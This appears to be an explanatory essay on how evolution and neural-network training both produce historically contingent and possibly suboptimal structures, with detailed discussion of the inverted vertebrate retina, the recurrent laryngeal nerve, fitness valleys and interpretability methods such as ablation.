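# Historically contingent and suboptimal structure in organisms and trained neural networks

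## How evolution and training build structure, and four claims to keep apart

Organisms and trained neural networks both reach their final form through many small changes, each starting from the result of the earlier ones. This history is often visible in organisms. The best-known example is the vertebrate retina, where the light-sensitive cells sit behind the neurons that carry their signals away. An engineer would probably have designed it differently. Biologists know many more such structures, and they often disagree about which are leftovers, which are poor designs and which have an undiscovered use.

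The same question now comes up for artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. A network's inner workings form during training without anyone designing them, and interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what they compute. Some of the parts they find may also be leftovers. This is one reason Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that her colleagues should examine a model's training history as well as the finished model.

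### Natural selection

In 1970, the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and these differences are heritable, meaning offspring tend to resemble their parents in these respects. Darwin's example was a wolf with unusually long legs. It runs faster, catches more prey, avoids starving and leaves more pups, many of them long-legged. After enough generations, most wolves in the population have long legs. The three conditions are adequate for most purposes, though philosophers have found edge cases. For example, a population can meet all three and still not change, because selection keeps two varieties in balance.

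New variants come from mutation, a change in the DNA that an organism passes on, often a copying error. Mutations arise without regard to what the organism could use. Fitness measures how a variant then fares: roughly, how many offspring its bearers can expect to leave in a given environment. Suppose a population has two varieties, the better one has a fitness advantage $s$, and its share of the population is $p$. In one generation, as Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes it, that share grows by

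$$\Delta p = \frac{sp(1-p)}{1+sp}.$$

A variety with a 1 per cent advantage gains about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when it makes up half the population. It takes about 920 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Each such change is slow, but a great many of them, each building on the last, can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye.

A trait can become common in a species, or even universal, without ever having helped its bearers. One way this happens is genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recommends picturing a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A small handful is less likely than a large one to match the urn's mix of colours, and if each handful stocks the urn for the next draw, one colour can eventually take over by chance.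 In selection, the person draws without the blindfold and can choose by colour. Since the 1950s, biologists have argued over whether drift or selection explains why the shells of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* are mostly pink in some places and mostly yellow or brown in others.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large language model has billions of weights. The weights start out random. Training then adjusts them as the model repeatedly predicts the next word in sentences from a vast body of text. The model's internal structure emerges "through trillions of tiny tweaks" (Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*).

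The direction of each tweak comes from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The procedure, gradient descent, works out for every weight at once how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

$$s \to s - \eta \nabla L.$$

Here $s$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes. The learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Calculating the slopes over all the training data would take far too long, so each step uses a random sample, which is why the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight is useful.

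A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds are two histories under the same rules. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. In The Gradient, Saphra recommends two published collections of models, Pythia and MultiBERTs, that include checkpoints saved during training. These give outsiders something like a fossil record, but far more complete than the one palaeontologists have.

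Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them through attention heads and a feedforward block. Attention heads carry information between tokens. In a model that predicts the next word, a head at each position gives every token so far a share of attention and copies in information mainly from those with the largest shares. The feedforward block works on each position separately. Because all these components add to the same lists, the effect of one can depend heavily on what the others do.

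A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove or overwrite its activity, and see what changes. They may replace the activity with zeros, its average over many inputs, or the component's activity on an unrelated input. The size of the resulting effect measures the component's causal importance, according to teaching material from the Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University.

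### What the two processes share

Arthur argues that evolution and training are instances of one process, which he calls cumulative selection. It needs a system whose features vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity that the system does not lose each gain at the next change. It does not need populations or offspring. In a neural network, the features are the weights and fitness is the negative of the loss. Weights far from a good solution soon change because they get large updates, while weights near one get small updates and persist.

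Mutation is random, but gradient descent calculates which way to move the weights. Arthur concedes this difference and compares training to selective breeding, where people also steer the outcome. The comparison is loose, because a breeder picks among puppies whose differences nobody planned, while gradient descent computes a direction for every weight before anything changes. Arthur says he includes neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead treats the random initial weights as the variation and gradient descent as the force that strengthens useful patterns and weakens the rest, but it also describes the process as highly directed. In that account the variation is there from the start, whereas mutation keeps supplying a population with new variants. Saphra, who likes the analogy more than most, grants that gradient descent "is not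 literally biological evolution".

A more modest resemblance survives all this. Both processes change an existing system in small steps, and neither has a plan. Arthur shows how much small steps can achieve with a combination lock of 23 lettered wheels that opens on one particular phrase. Someone who tries one random combination per second can expect to wait about $10^{25}$ years. If each correct letter stays in place once found, the expected wait falls to about ten minutes, even when the letters have to come right in order from left to right. (Evolution has no target phrase, as Arthur is careful to say; the lock only measures how fast gains accumulate.)

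His other example, changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, shows how requiring every stage to be viable can make a route longer. If any string of letters is allowed along the way, four changes are enough. If every stage has to be an English word, one route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, which takes five changes because the third letter has to change twice. The requirement that each stage be a word represents the requirement that each generation of organisms be able to live. It is much less clear whether a half-trained network faces any comparable requirement.

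### Four claims about a structure

Four claims about an odd piece of structure each need their own evidence: that it is an accident of history, that it is badly designed, that it does nothing, and that something else does the same job. People tend to make several of these claims at once.

A structure is *contingent* if it would probably have been different had the earlier history gone differently. Driving on the left is an example. Either side works if everybody keeps to it, which fits the economist H. Peyton Young's definition of a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation with more than one equilibrium. Marginal Revolution's *Switching conventions* (2004) put the share of the world's population that drives on the left at about 32 per cent. Okinawa drove on the right under American administration and switched back to the left in 1978, in line with the rest of Japan.

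A structure is *suboptimal* if it is worse, on a stated measure, than another structure that could do the same job with the same materials. Suppose a cashier has no nickels and owes a customer thirty cents. He always hands over the largest coin that doesn't exceed what he still owes, so he gives a quarter and five pennies. That is six coins, when three dimes would have been enough. He makes no mistake at any step, but he uses extra coins because he doesn't look ahead.

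A structure is *useless* if it contributes nothing to performance on the inputs or in the environment being considered. For example, many plastic bottles have a thin raised seam down the side where the two halves of the mould met. The seam does not help the bottle hold water.

A structure is *redundant* if it does a job that another part also does or can take over. A redundant structure can still be useful, as a spare tyre is when another tyre is punctured.

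Each of these examples fits one of the labels and none of the other three, so no claim entails another. Driving on the left is no worse than driving on the right, traffic needs some such rule, and there is no backup rule to replace it. The cashier's six coins are not contingent, because his method produces the same six every time, and all of them are needed to make up the sum. The seam appears on any bottle from a two-part mould, whatever the history of the factory. It doesn't reduce how much water the bottle holds, and it has no function, so it cannot duplicate another part's. Motorists would have a reason to carry a spare tyre in any history with punctures, and the spare gets them home perfectly well.

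The labels also depend on what one measures and over what range of conditions. Someone who watched only journeys without a puncture would conclude that the spare tyre was useless. The cashier's method looks poor when judged by the number of coins, but rather better when one also considers how long he spends thinking.

Economists have long argued over the difference between contingent and suboptimal outcomes. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, distinguishes three kinds of path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the route taken as well as on the final conditions. In the first, the dependence does no harm, as when a person parts his hair on the left one morning and then does so for life. In the second, a choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, which is possible at least in theory, people end up with the worse option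 even though a better one was known and within reach. Liebowitz and Margolis object that other economists demonstrate the first kind, which is everywhere, and then write as though they had demonstrated the third, which is very hard to demonstrate. Evolution and gradient descent involve no one who could have known better, so the question of blame does not arise, but whether a better structure exists is still a separate question from whether history shaped the present one.

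The standard example in that debate is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it was inferior to a rival layout by August Dvorak and survived because of when it was adopted. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that it was inferior. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY is neither inferior nor an accident of history, and finds that it and its relatives, such as AZERTY and QWERTZ, were efficient answers to their users' needs and technical problems. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trace the design to deliberate creative work and an intellectual property strategy. If they are right, there were reasons for the layout in the nineteenth century, but it would still take a typing trial to find out whether another layout is faster today.

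The evidence for neural networks divides in the same way. An attention head that forms under one random seed but not another is contingent, but that doesn't show whether the network would be better off without it. Showing that the network's way of doing a task is suboptimal requires finding a better way that the same network could have used. If ablating a head changes nothing, the head may be useless, or it may be redundant because another component does the same work. Other components may also start compensating only after the head is removed, without any retraining, which interpretability researchers call self-repair.

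Separating the four claims lets us ask, for each one, why natural selection keeps that kind of structure, whether we should expect gradient descent to keep it too, and how a researcher could test whether a suspected circuit is an example of it.

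## What "suboptimal" means: the inverted retina

Whether a structure is suboptimal depends on what it is compared with, and arguments about bad design in nature often go wrong because the two sides have different alternatives in mind. A critic might be using any of at least three standards.

The engineer's standard compares a structure with anything a designer could build, from any material. The same-tissue standard allows any arrangement of the cells and tissues that the animal already has. This is the one that matches the definition of suboptimal used here, with its condition of the same materials. The reachable standard is the most lenient. It allows only the arrangements that the animal's ancestors could have arrived at by small changes, each of which left an animal able to live and breed. If $q$ is the score on whatever measure one has chosen, then

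$$\max_{\text{reachable}} q \;\le\; \max_{\text{same tissue}} q \;\le\; \max_{\text{any design}} q,$$

because each set of designs on the left is part of the set to its right. A structure can therefore be the best reachable one and still be worse than something the same tissues could form.

Nerve fibres show how the standards differ. A fast human nerve fibre carries signals at about 100 metres per second, while a copper cable carries them at more than half the speed of light. The fibre fails the engineer's standard, but it may still pass the same-tissue standard, because no animal can grow a copper cable. The squid's giant axon, the fibre that sets off its escape jet, conducts at roughly 25 metres per second and needs to be about half a millimetre thick to do so. Vertebrate fibres wrapped in myelin, a sheath of tightly wound cell membrane, reach that speed at about a hundredth of the thickness.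 Squids have membranes and supporting cells too, so their axon fails the same-tissue standard on speed for a given thickness. It may still pass the reachable standard, if no series of viable steps led from the axons of a squid's ancestors to wrapped ones. That is hard to know, but some shrimps evolved a wrapping of their own, so at least some invertebrates had a route.

People who call the vertebrate retina badly designed rarely say which standard they mean, and the answer changes how good their case is.

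### From the lens to the receptors

Light passes through the cornea, the lens and the clear jelly that fills the eyeball, and then reaches the front surface of the retina. There it first crosses the output fibres, or axons, of the ganglion cells, and then the ganglion cells themselves. Next come a layer of synapses (the contacts where nerve cells pass on signals), a layer of bipolar, horizontal and amacrine cells, and a second layer of synapses. The light then reaches the receptors: rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in bright light and distinguish colours. It passes through the receptors' cell bodies before it reaches their light-sensitive parts, the outer segments, which point away from the lens. Behind the outer segments are the pigment epithelium, a single sheet of dark cells, and the choroid, a dense bed of blood vessels.

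The signal travels in the opposite direction to the light. Rods and cones pass it to bipolar cells. *Shedding light on dark adaptation* describes how ganglion cells then combine the signals they receive and send the result to the brain. Their axons run across the front of the retina, so they must pass through it to leave the eye. They do so at a single hole, the blind spot, where there is no room for receptors. In humans it is about five degrees wide, enough to cover ten full moons in a row. People rarely notice it because each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot.

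The arrangement follows from how the eye forms in the embryo. The retina grows out of the brain, which begins as a flat sheet on the embryo's surface. The sheet rolls up into a tube, so the surface that faced outwards now lines the inside. On each side of the future forebrain, a hollow bulge grows towards the skin and then collapses into a cup with two walls. The inner wall becomes the retina and the outer wall becomes the pigment epithelium. Receptors grow their outer segments on the side that used to line the tube, and after the collapse that side faces the pigment epithelium, away from the lens. This is the textbook account, but *An enigmatic translocation of the vertebrate primordial eye field* argues that it no longer fits everything embryologists have observed, because the sheet unfolds in a more complicated way than they used to think.

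### The octopus

An octopus also has a camera eye, with a single lens and a retina, but its receptors face the light. The axons leave from the back of the retina, so the octopus has no blind spot. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (Hanke and Kelber, 2020) gives the eye's diameter as roughly 20 millimetres, compared with 24 for a human eye. That is large for an animal that can weigh a few hundred grams. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved their camera eyes independently, and the octopus's eye develops mostly from tissue at the body surface.

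Octopus and human retinas differ in how much processing they do, as well as in orientation. The octopus retina has no layers of bipolar and ganglion cells. Its receptors send their signals directly to the optic lobes, large parts of the brain that do the processing. In a human eye, more than a hundred million receptors feed about a million ganglion cells, so much of the processing happens before signals leave the eye. An octopus avoids having neurons in front of its receptors partly because it has hardly any neurons in its retina. To measure the disadvantage of inversion, we would have to compare our retina with one that had the same neurons behind its receptors, and no known vertebrate has one.

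The receptors also differ. Animals have two main types, which enlarge their light-sensitive membrane in different ways. Ciliary receptors, such as our rods and cones, use a modified cilium, a hair-like projection of the cell. Rhabdomeric receptors, such as the octopus's, use tiny, densely packed folds.

### The charge, and what the layers cost

The biologist Nathan Lents, who discussed the inverted retina in his book *Human Errors*, notes that people often credit him with the example, although many biologists had used it before him. In *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, Lents (2023) names Richard Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale* (2004) as perhaps the most famous case. The argument is that light has to pass through tissue that scatters it, that the wiring creates a blind spot, and that neither would happen if the receptors faced forwards. Lents criticizes only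 the retina's orientation, and grants that vertebrate eyes are in many ways more advanced than those of cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squids.

He is right by an engineer's standard, but engineers have built light sensors the same way. The sensor chips in early digital cameras had metal wiring in front of the light-sensitive elements because they were easier to make that way. Manufacturers later flipped the chips so that more light reached these elements.

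The tissue in front of the receptors scatters some of the incoming light. Earlier measurements put the share that the retina scatters back towards the lens at 1 to 5 per cent. In *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007) estimate that the total scattering is at least twice that, because most tissue scatters light mainly forwards. Forward-scattered light still reaches the receptors, but it hits the wrong ones and washes out the image.

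In mice, the worst obstacle is the receptors themselves. Rods make up around 80 per cent of the cells in a mouse retina, and their nuclei form a layer about 55 micrometres thick in front of the outer segments. In *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity in mice*, Subramanian, Weigert and colleagues (2019) projected striped patterns through freshly removed retinas. Retinas from mutant mice without receptors let through 49 per cent more image detail than normal ones. This loss of detail in normal retinas is also a result of inversion, because a receptor that points towards the light can keep its nucleus behind its light-sensitive part. The loss is probably smaller in animals active by day, whose layer of rod nuclei is thinner.

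### Repairs

Franze and colleagues also found that Müller cells let light pass well through the layers, which makes the layers less of a problem. These supporting cells run through the whole thickness of the retina, about 150 micrometres, in the direction the light travels. Looking at guinea pig retinas under a microscope, the team saw a regular pattern of bright spots where light came through well, and dyes showed that each spot was a Müller cell.

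An optical fibre traps light because its core has a higher refractive index than its surroundings, meaning that light travels more slowly in it. The main stalk of a Müller cell has an index of 1.380 on average, against 1.358 for the neurons nearby. Whether this is enough depends on the width of the fibre and the colour of the light, which engineers combine in one number:

$$V = \frac{\pi d}{\lambda}\sqrt{n_1^2 - n_2^2}.$$

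Here $d$ is the diameter of the fibre, $\lambda$ the wavelength, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the refractive indices inside and outside the fibre. The larger $V$ is, the more tightly the fibre holds the light. For Müller cells, $V$ was 2.6 to 2.9 in deep red light and 3.6 to 4.0 in blue-green light, which is enough to carry light with little loss. $V$ stays nearly constant along the cell, even though the cell's width varies.

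Franze and colleagues then used laser beams to hold single living cells between the ends of two glass fibres, and shone light from one fibre towards the other. When they deliberately pointed the fibres slightly past each other, up to nine times as much light arrived with a Müller cell in the gap as without one. This shows that the cell can catch and redirect light, but it doesn't mean that Müller cells make the retinal image nine times brighter. Although an isolated cell is in simpler surroundings than one in the retina, *Müller Glial Cell-Provided Cellular Light Guidance through the Vital Guinea-Pig Retina* reports that the cells also reduce scattering and keep a beam narrow in living retinas.

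Amichai Labin and Erez Ribak, at the Technion in Israel, took the idea further. The Technion's *Color sorting in the retina by natural optical fibers*, an account of the group's results, reports that Müller cells guide green and red light to the cones and let blue and violet light leak out to the surrounding rods. The university says this improves daytime vision away from the centre of gaze by up to ten times without harming night vision, and that it explains the retina's seemingly inverted structure.

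Light guides help an eye that already has neurons in front of its receptors, so they don't explain why the retina is inverted. With the receptors in front, there would be much less to guide the light past. The tenfold figure measures what colour sorting adds to an inverted retina, so it can't be used to judge whether inversion itself is an advantage. Colour sorting may be a small benefit in its own right, but it doesn't require inversion, because a coloured filter in or in front of a receptor can separate wavelengths whichever way the receptor faces. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*, which presents Labin and Ribak's work, adds that all vertebrates have the arrangement and takes this as a sign of efficiency. But all vertebrates would also have it if they had inherited it from a common ancestor and been unable to change it.

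Mice have a different repair. In most cells, the densest DNA sits in several clumps and along the edge of the nucleus. In the rods of nocturnal mammals, the clumps merge into one at the centre, so the nucleus scatters less light sideways. Subramanian and colleagues tested this with mice genetically altered so that most rods never complete the merger. Normal adult retinas scored 1.9 times as high as the altered ones on the Strehl ratio, a standard measure of optical quality. In light about as dim as moonlight, normal mice were also better at following faint moving stripes, with an overall gain in contrast sensitivity of 18 to 27 per cent. At the brightness of a computer monitor, there was no significant difference. This is one of the few cases where researchers have traced a repair to its effect on what the animal can see.

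The fovea, a small pit in the human retina that provides our sharpest vision, is the most drastic repair. The inner layers are pushed aside there, so light reaches the cones almost unobstructed. Müller cells could not guide light to each cone separately, because the fovea has more cones than Müller cells, according to vision-research.eu. Light guidance may still play some part at the very centre, where *The anatomy of the foveola reinvestigated* describes unusual Müller cells that, in monkeys, have the properties of optical fibres. Clearing the neurons away works only for a small patch, because the displaced cells pile up around the rim.

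All of these repairs are evidence that the layers in front of the receptors do harm, but also that the harm remaining in a living eye is modest. Eagles, for example, have inverted retinas and the sharpest eyesight measured in any animal.

### Advantages that come from the inversion

Two other replies would, if they are right, show that inversion is good for something.

One advantage of an inverted retina is that it saves space. A camera eye needs a gap between lens and receptors, because light has to travel some distance before it comes into focus. An inverted retina puts its neurons in that gap, so they need no extra room. Suppose the receptors lie 1 millimetre from the centre of a round eye and the neural layers are 150 micrometres thick. Moving those layers behind the receptors would increase the eye's radius to 1.15 millimetres and its volume by 52 per cent. If the receptors lie 12 millimetres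 from the centre, roughly as in a human eye, the same change adds about 4 per cent to the volume.

So saving space matters mostly to small animals, and it is much less clear that it helps a large animal such as a horse. For some small animals, the benefit could be large. A zebrafish larva's eyes make up nearly a quarter of its body volume and contain about half of its central neurons. The earliest vertebrates were small too, so saving space may have helped image-forming eyes to evolve. An octopus-like larva could move the neurons from its eye to its brain, but it would then need a bigger brain and a thicker optic nerve.

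The other reply is that the outer segments of rods and cones need close contact with the tissues that maintain them. Rods and cones use a great deal of oxygen, and a rod replaces about a tenth of its outer segment every day. The pigment epithelium swallows the discarded tips and restores used light-sensitive pigment, while the choroid behind it supplies blood. If the outer segments pointed towards the lens, the dark pigment cells and the blood vessels would have to be in front of them, where they would block far more light than a few layers of transparent neurons do.

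Vertebrate receptors' dependence on the pigment epithelium is a good reason not to turn them round and leave everything else alone, but it is a weaker reason to think that inversion was originally the better choice. Rhabdomeric receptors like the octopus's can restore their pigment using light, and they manage without a sheet of pigment cells at their tips. Vertebrate receptors may have come to depend on the pigment epithelium because the two layers were already next to each other. *The Origin of the Vertebrate Eye* lays out a scenario in which ciliary receptors came to need this contact as the eye evolved. *Shedding light on dark adaptation* notes that Müller cells also help cones recover quickly in constant bright light, so the pigment epithelium is not the only supplier. The close contact also has a drawback. The retina and the pigment epithelium never fuse, so they can separate, and a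 detached retina can go blind.

Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, defend inversion more generally. They argue that it has many notable evolutionary benefits, and that evolution might never have exploited these if vertebrates had started the other way round. The second claim is about history, and it leaves open the possibility that an eye that started with forward-facing receptors might have acquired different benefits. Nobody can say which set would be better. The argument does show that the overall effect of inversion can't be judged from its disadvantages alone.

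The inverted retina therefore fails the engineer's standard. Under the same-tissue standard, the result depends on the measure and the animal. Inversion makes the light path less clear but saves space in a small eye, and nobody has the comparison needed to judge overall performance. The reachable standard is even harder to apply, because it requires knowing what the ancestor looked like.

### Where the orientation came from

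Kafetzis, Bok and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Biology* that both vertebrate retinas derive from a single light-sensitive organ in the middle of an ancestor's head. Their argument starts from the fact that the vertebrate retina combines two lineages of receptor cell that are mostly separate in other animals. In most animals with a left and a right side, the eyes on the sides of the head use mainly rhabdomeric receptors, while ciliary receptors sit near the midline and serve functions other than vision. Our eyes are on the sides of the head, but their rods and cones are ciliary, while their ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells belong to the rhabdomeric lineage.

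According to the proposal, an ancestor of vertebrates began living in a burrow and filtering food from the water, and lost the eyes on the sides of its head. It kept a group of receptors of both types in the middle of its head. Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, dates this animal to about 560 million years ago and describes what may have happened next. Some of its descendants began to swim, and a cup formed on either side of this median organ. The cups let them tell where light was coming from and so stay upright. The cups later moved to the sides of the head and became retinas, while the rest of the organ became the pineal gland, which helps set the daily rhythm of sleep in humans. Bipolar cells connected the two receptor lineages into one circuit.

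This is a hypothesis, and no one has found a fossil of the one-eyed animal. The press release from Lund University, reprinted as SciTechDaily's *Humans owe their eyes to a tiny one eyed cyclops*, makes stronger claims than the paper. In it, Nilsson says that "we now also understand the origin of the neural circuits" in the retina. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who was not involved, told Zimmer that the idea is compelling but that "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing cells from the pineal gland and the retina in many vertebrates, which should be deeply similar if the two organs have a common origin. Baden said his group had begun to do this in zebrafish. Vertebrate fossils from 518 million years ago show what look like four eyes, two at the sides and two on top, all with lenses and retinas. The hypothesis did not predict these extra eyes. Nilsson speculates that a duplication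 of the whole genome produced the second pair. An older hypothesis, in *Vision and retina evolution*, also used genome duplication to explain how vertebrates came to have several light-sensing organs.

The median-eye proposal mostly explains which cells the retina contains. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (2024), by the independent researcher Jan Oomens, addresses the retina's orientation. Oomens starts with a flat patch of receptors that face the light. If the patch sinks in, it becomes a cup whose receptors still face the light, as in the octopus. If it bulges out, it becomes a transparent ball on a stalk, with the receptors spread over its surface. Light that enters the front of the ball crosses it and reaches the receptors at the back from the inside, so these receptors face away from it. In simulations with 300 receptors, an average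 of 219 (73 per cent) ended up on the back half. Once an opaque layer grew over the outside of the ball and blocked direct light, only the inverted retina would have been useful.

Oomens says the inversion may have been unavoidable, but in his model it is unavoidable only if the patch bulges. The model doesn't determine whether the patch bulged or sank, which depended on history. The calculation also shows only that the geometry could work. It starts with a pair of patches, one on each side, so it and the account based on a single organ in the middle are unlikely both to be right as they stand.

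There is separate evidence that the retina's orientation is contingent. Camera eyes evolved at least twice, once with the receptors facing the light and once with them facing away, and in both groups the orientation matches the tissue that the eye develops from. In spiders, the receptors face the light in the principal eyes and away from it in most of the others. If optics alone determined the orientation, we would expect it to vary less. There is good evidence that the vertebrate retina would probably have been different after a different early history, but not that it is worse than the retina that history would have produced.

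### A nerve that takes the long way round

The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a better example of a wasteful structure. It controls most of the muscles of the larynx (voice box), which is not far below the brain. The nerve's fibres leave the brain inside the vagus nerve and travel down the neck, past the larynx. On the left side, they continue into the chest, branch off, loop under the aorta close to the heart, and climb back up to the larynx. On the right, they loop under another artery a little higher.

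In a giraffe, the recurrent laryngeal nerve runs down a neck about two metres long and back up, a route usually estimated at about four and a half metres. A direct route would be well under half a metre. At 50 metres per second, a reasonable speed for a large nerve fibre, the extra four metres delay each signal by 80 milliseconds.

The explanation again lies in how the embryo develops. In fish, branches of the vagus nerve take a short route to the gills, passing behind the arteries that serve them. The larynx and its nerve come from the same part of the body plan. In animals with necks, the heart moves down into the chest as the embryo grows, and the artery pulls the loop of nerve down with it.

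As with the retina, some have disputed that the recurrent laryngeal nerve is badly designed. It sends branches to the windpipe, the gullet and the region of the heart, so the detour has some use. But this explains only the route of the fibres that end there. The vagus passes close to the same organs and could supply them itself, and the fibres that end in the larynx gain nothing from passing through the chest. The longer route delays signals, though this may not matter much to a giraffe, which swallows and breathes without apparent trouble. The detour also carries a risk, at least in humans, because an enlarged aorta or a tumour in the chest can press on the nerve and paralyse a vocal cord.

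Most importantly, a shorter nerve works. The superior laryngeal nerve, another branch of the vagus, goes straight to the larynx. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the artery that normally holds down the right recurrent nerve develops along a different path, and the nerve runs directly from the neck to the larynx. These people usually speak normally, and many find out only when a surgeon operates on their thyroid. The usual nerve's length therefore fails the same-tissue standard, because the same tissues can form a shorter nerve that works.

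Even for the nerve, it is unclear whether selection could have reached a better arrangement. The unusual artery that accompanies the shorter nerve sometimes presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult. On the left side, the nerve loops round a vessel that a fetus needs for its circulation, so freeing it would mean rebuilding the arteries as well. Whether selection could have made such changes, to a nerve or to a retina, depends on what the intermediate stages would have been like. But some people do have the shorter nerve, and a doctor can compare their voices with everyone else's, whereas no vertebrate has its retina the other way round for us to test its eyesight.

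## Why natural selection cannot start a design again

An engineer who dislikes a design can throw it away and begin with a blank sheet of paper. A lineage of animals can't do that, because its members have to go on living and breeding while the design changes. The argument behind this rests on four premises:

1. Selection acts only on variants that exist.
2. Each intermediate stage has to compete, when it appears, with everything else alive at the time.
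3. Selection has no foresight, so a benefit that lies in the future does nothing for a mutation now.
4. An organism's parts depend on one another, so a change to an early or widely used part disturbs much else.

If these are true, lineages will tend to improve the design they have, even when a different one would be better. The strength of this tendency depends partly on quantities that biologists can calculate or measure.

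### The jet engine and the tinkerer

The designers of the first jet engine began with a clean drawing board. Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, imagines that they instead had to turn a propeller engine into a jet by changing one nut, screw or rivet at a time. Each intermediate engine would have to get an aeroplane off the ground and be better than the one before. The result would be a weird contraption, if it flew at all. He explains the giraffe's laryngeal nerve in the same way: each small lengthening of the neck required only a little more nerve, whereas a new route would have required a major mutation and disrupted the early embryo. The biologist Sydney Brenner joked about selection favouring a useless mutation in the Cambrian because "it might come in handy in the Cretaceous". Selection cannot favour a mutation for its future usefulness, so it could not have prepared for giraffes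 in advance.

The rule that each engine must be better than the last is too strict for biology, where a stage that is no better than the one before, or even slightly worse, sometimes spreads by chance. Much of the argument depends on how often this happens.

*Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer. Unlike an engineer, who has a plan and materials and tools made for the job, a tinkerer makes something workable from string, bits of wood and old cardboard without knowing beforehand what it will be. Jacob's example is the lung. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger gullet wall absorbed more oxygen, so selection favoured pouches in it, and the pouches became lungs.

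*Evolution and Tinkering* also treats organisms' imperfections as marks of tinkering. According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, Darwin had already compared evolution to tinkering, but only to describe how it proceeds, and Jacob later tied the comparison to imperfection. A lung that began as a pouch of the gullet can still work well, however, so the claim that tinkering's products are worse than they could be needs a further argument.

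### Hills and valleys

The argument that natural selection cannot start a design again usually begins with the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. A fitness landscape gives every possible genotype a height equal to its fitness, and places genotypes that differ by one mutation next to each other. Selection pushes a population uphill. *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, by Blount, Lenski and Losos, explains that a population on a smooth landscape with one peak will eventually reach it, but on a rugged landscape the outcome depends more on where the population starts. The population may climb a low hill and stay there, because every way off leads down.

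Crossing the smallest possible fitness valley takes two mutations. For example, mutations A and B might each be slightly harmful alone but helpful together.

| Mutations carried | Fitness |
|---|---|
| neither | 1.00 |
| A only | 0.99 |
| B only | 0.99 |
| A and B | 1.05 |

Geneticists use the term epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. In sign epistasis, the other mutations can make a harmful mutation helpful or a helpful one harmful. For example, individuals with two particular mutations might do 5 per cent better than the rest, while those with only one do 1 per cent worse. The population would have to go through the less fit individuals to reach the combination.

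Valleys of this sort separate the warning patterns of some butterflies in the American tropics. Bad-tasting species gain from looking alike, because predators need to learn only one pattern. Dawkins quotes the biologist J. R. G. Turner, who found six distinct patterns among the long-winged butterflies of the rainforest, each shared by a different group of species. The groups live side by side and might be safer still if they all shared one pattern, but a butterfly halfway between two patterns would resemble neither, and predators would have no reason to avoid it. Turner concluded that two patterns are virtually unable to converge once they differ by more than a single mutation can bridge. Even so, the European moth *Zygaena ephialtes* belongs to one such group in the north and has switched to another in the south.

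### The chance of getting through a valley

Genetic drift can take a population downhill. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, give the standard formula for the chance that one new mutant's descendants eventually take over the whole population:

$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of individuals and $s$ is the mutation's effect on fitness, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. The formula is for haploid organisms, such as bacteria, which carry one copy of each gene. As $s$ approaches zero, $P$ approaches $1/N$, because a neutral mutation in one individual has the same chance as the corresponding gene in any other.

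With $s = -0.01$ and a population of 100, the numerator is −0.0202 and the denominator is −6.39, so the harmful mutation's chance of fixation is about 0.003, about a third of the 0.01 chance for a neutral mutation. With a population ten times larger, the denominator is about −485 million and the chance falls to practically zero, about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, compared with 0.001 for a neutral mutation.

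Dawkins concludes from this that a spell of weak selection and drift can eventually lead to a better design, because selection by itself keeps populations on the low hills. He says this was Wright's view too, and that people have often misread Wright as proposing drift as an alternative to adaptation. Wright thought that drift alone led to degeneration and extinction. A population small enough for drift to carry it across one valley will also pick up slightly harmful mutations that don't lead to a higher hill.

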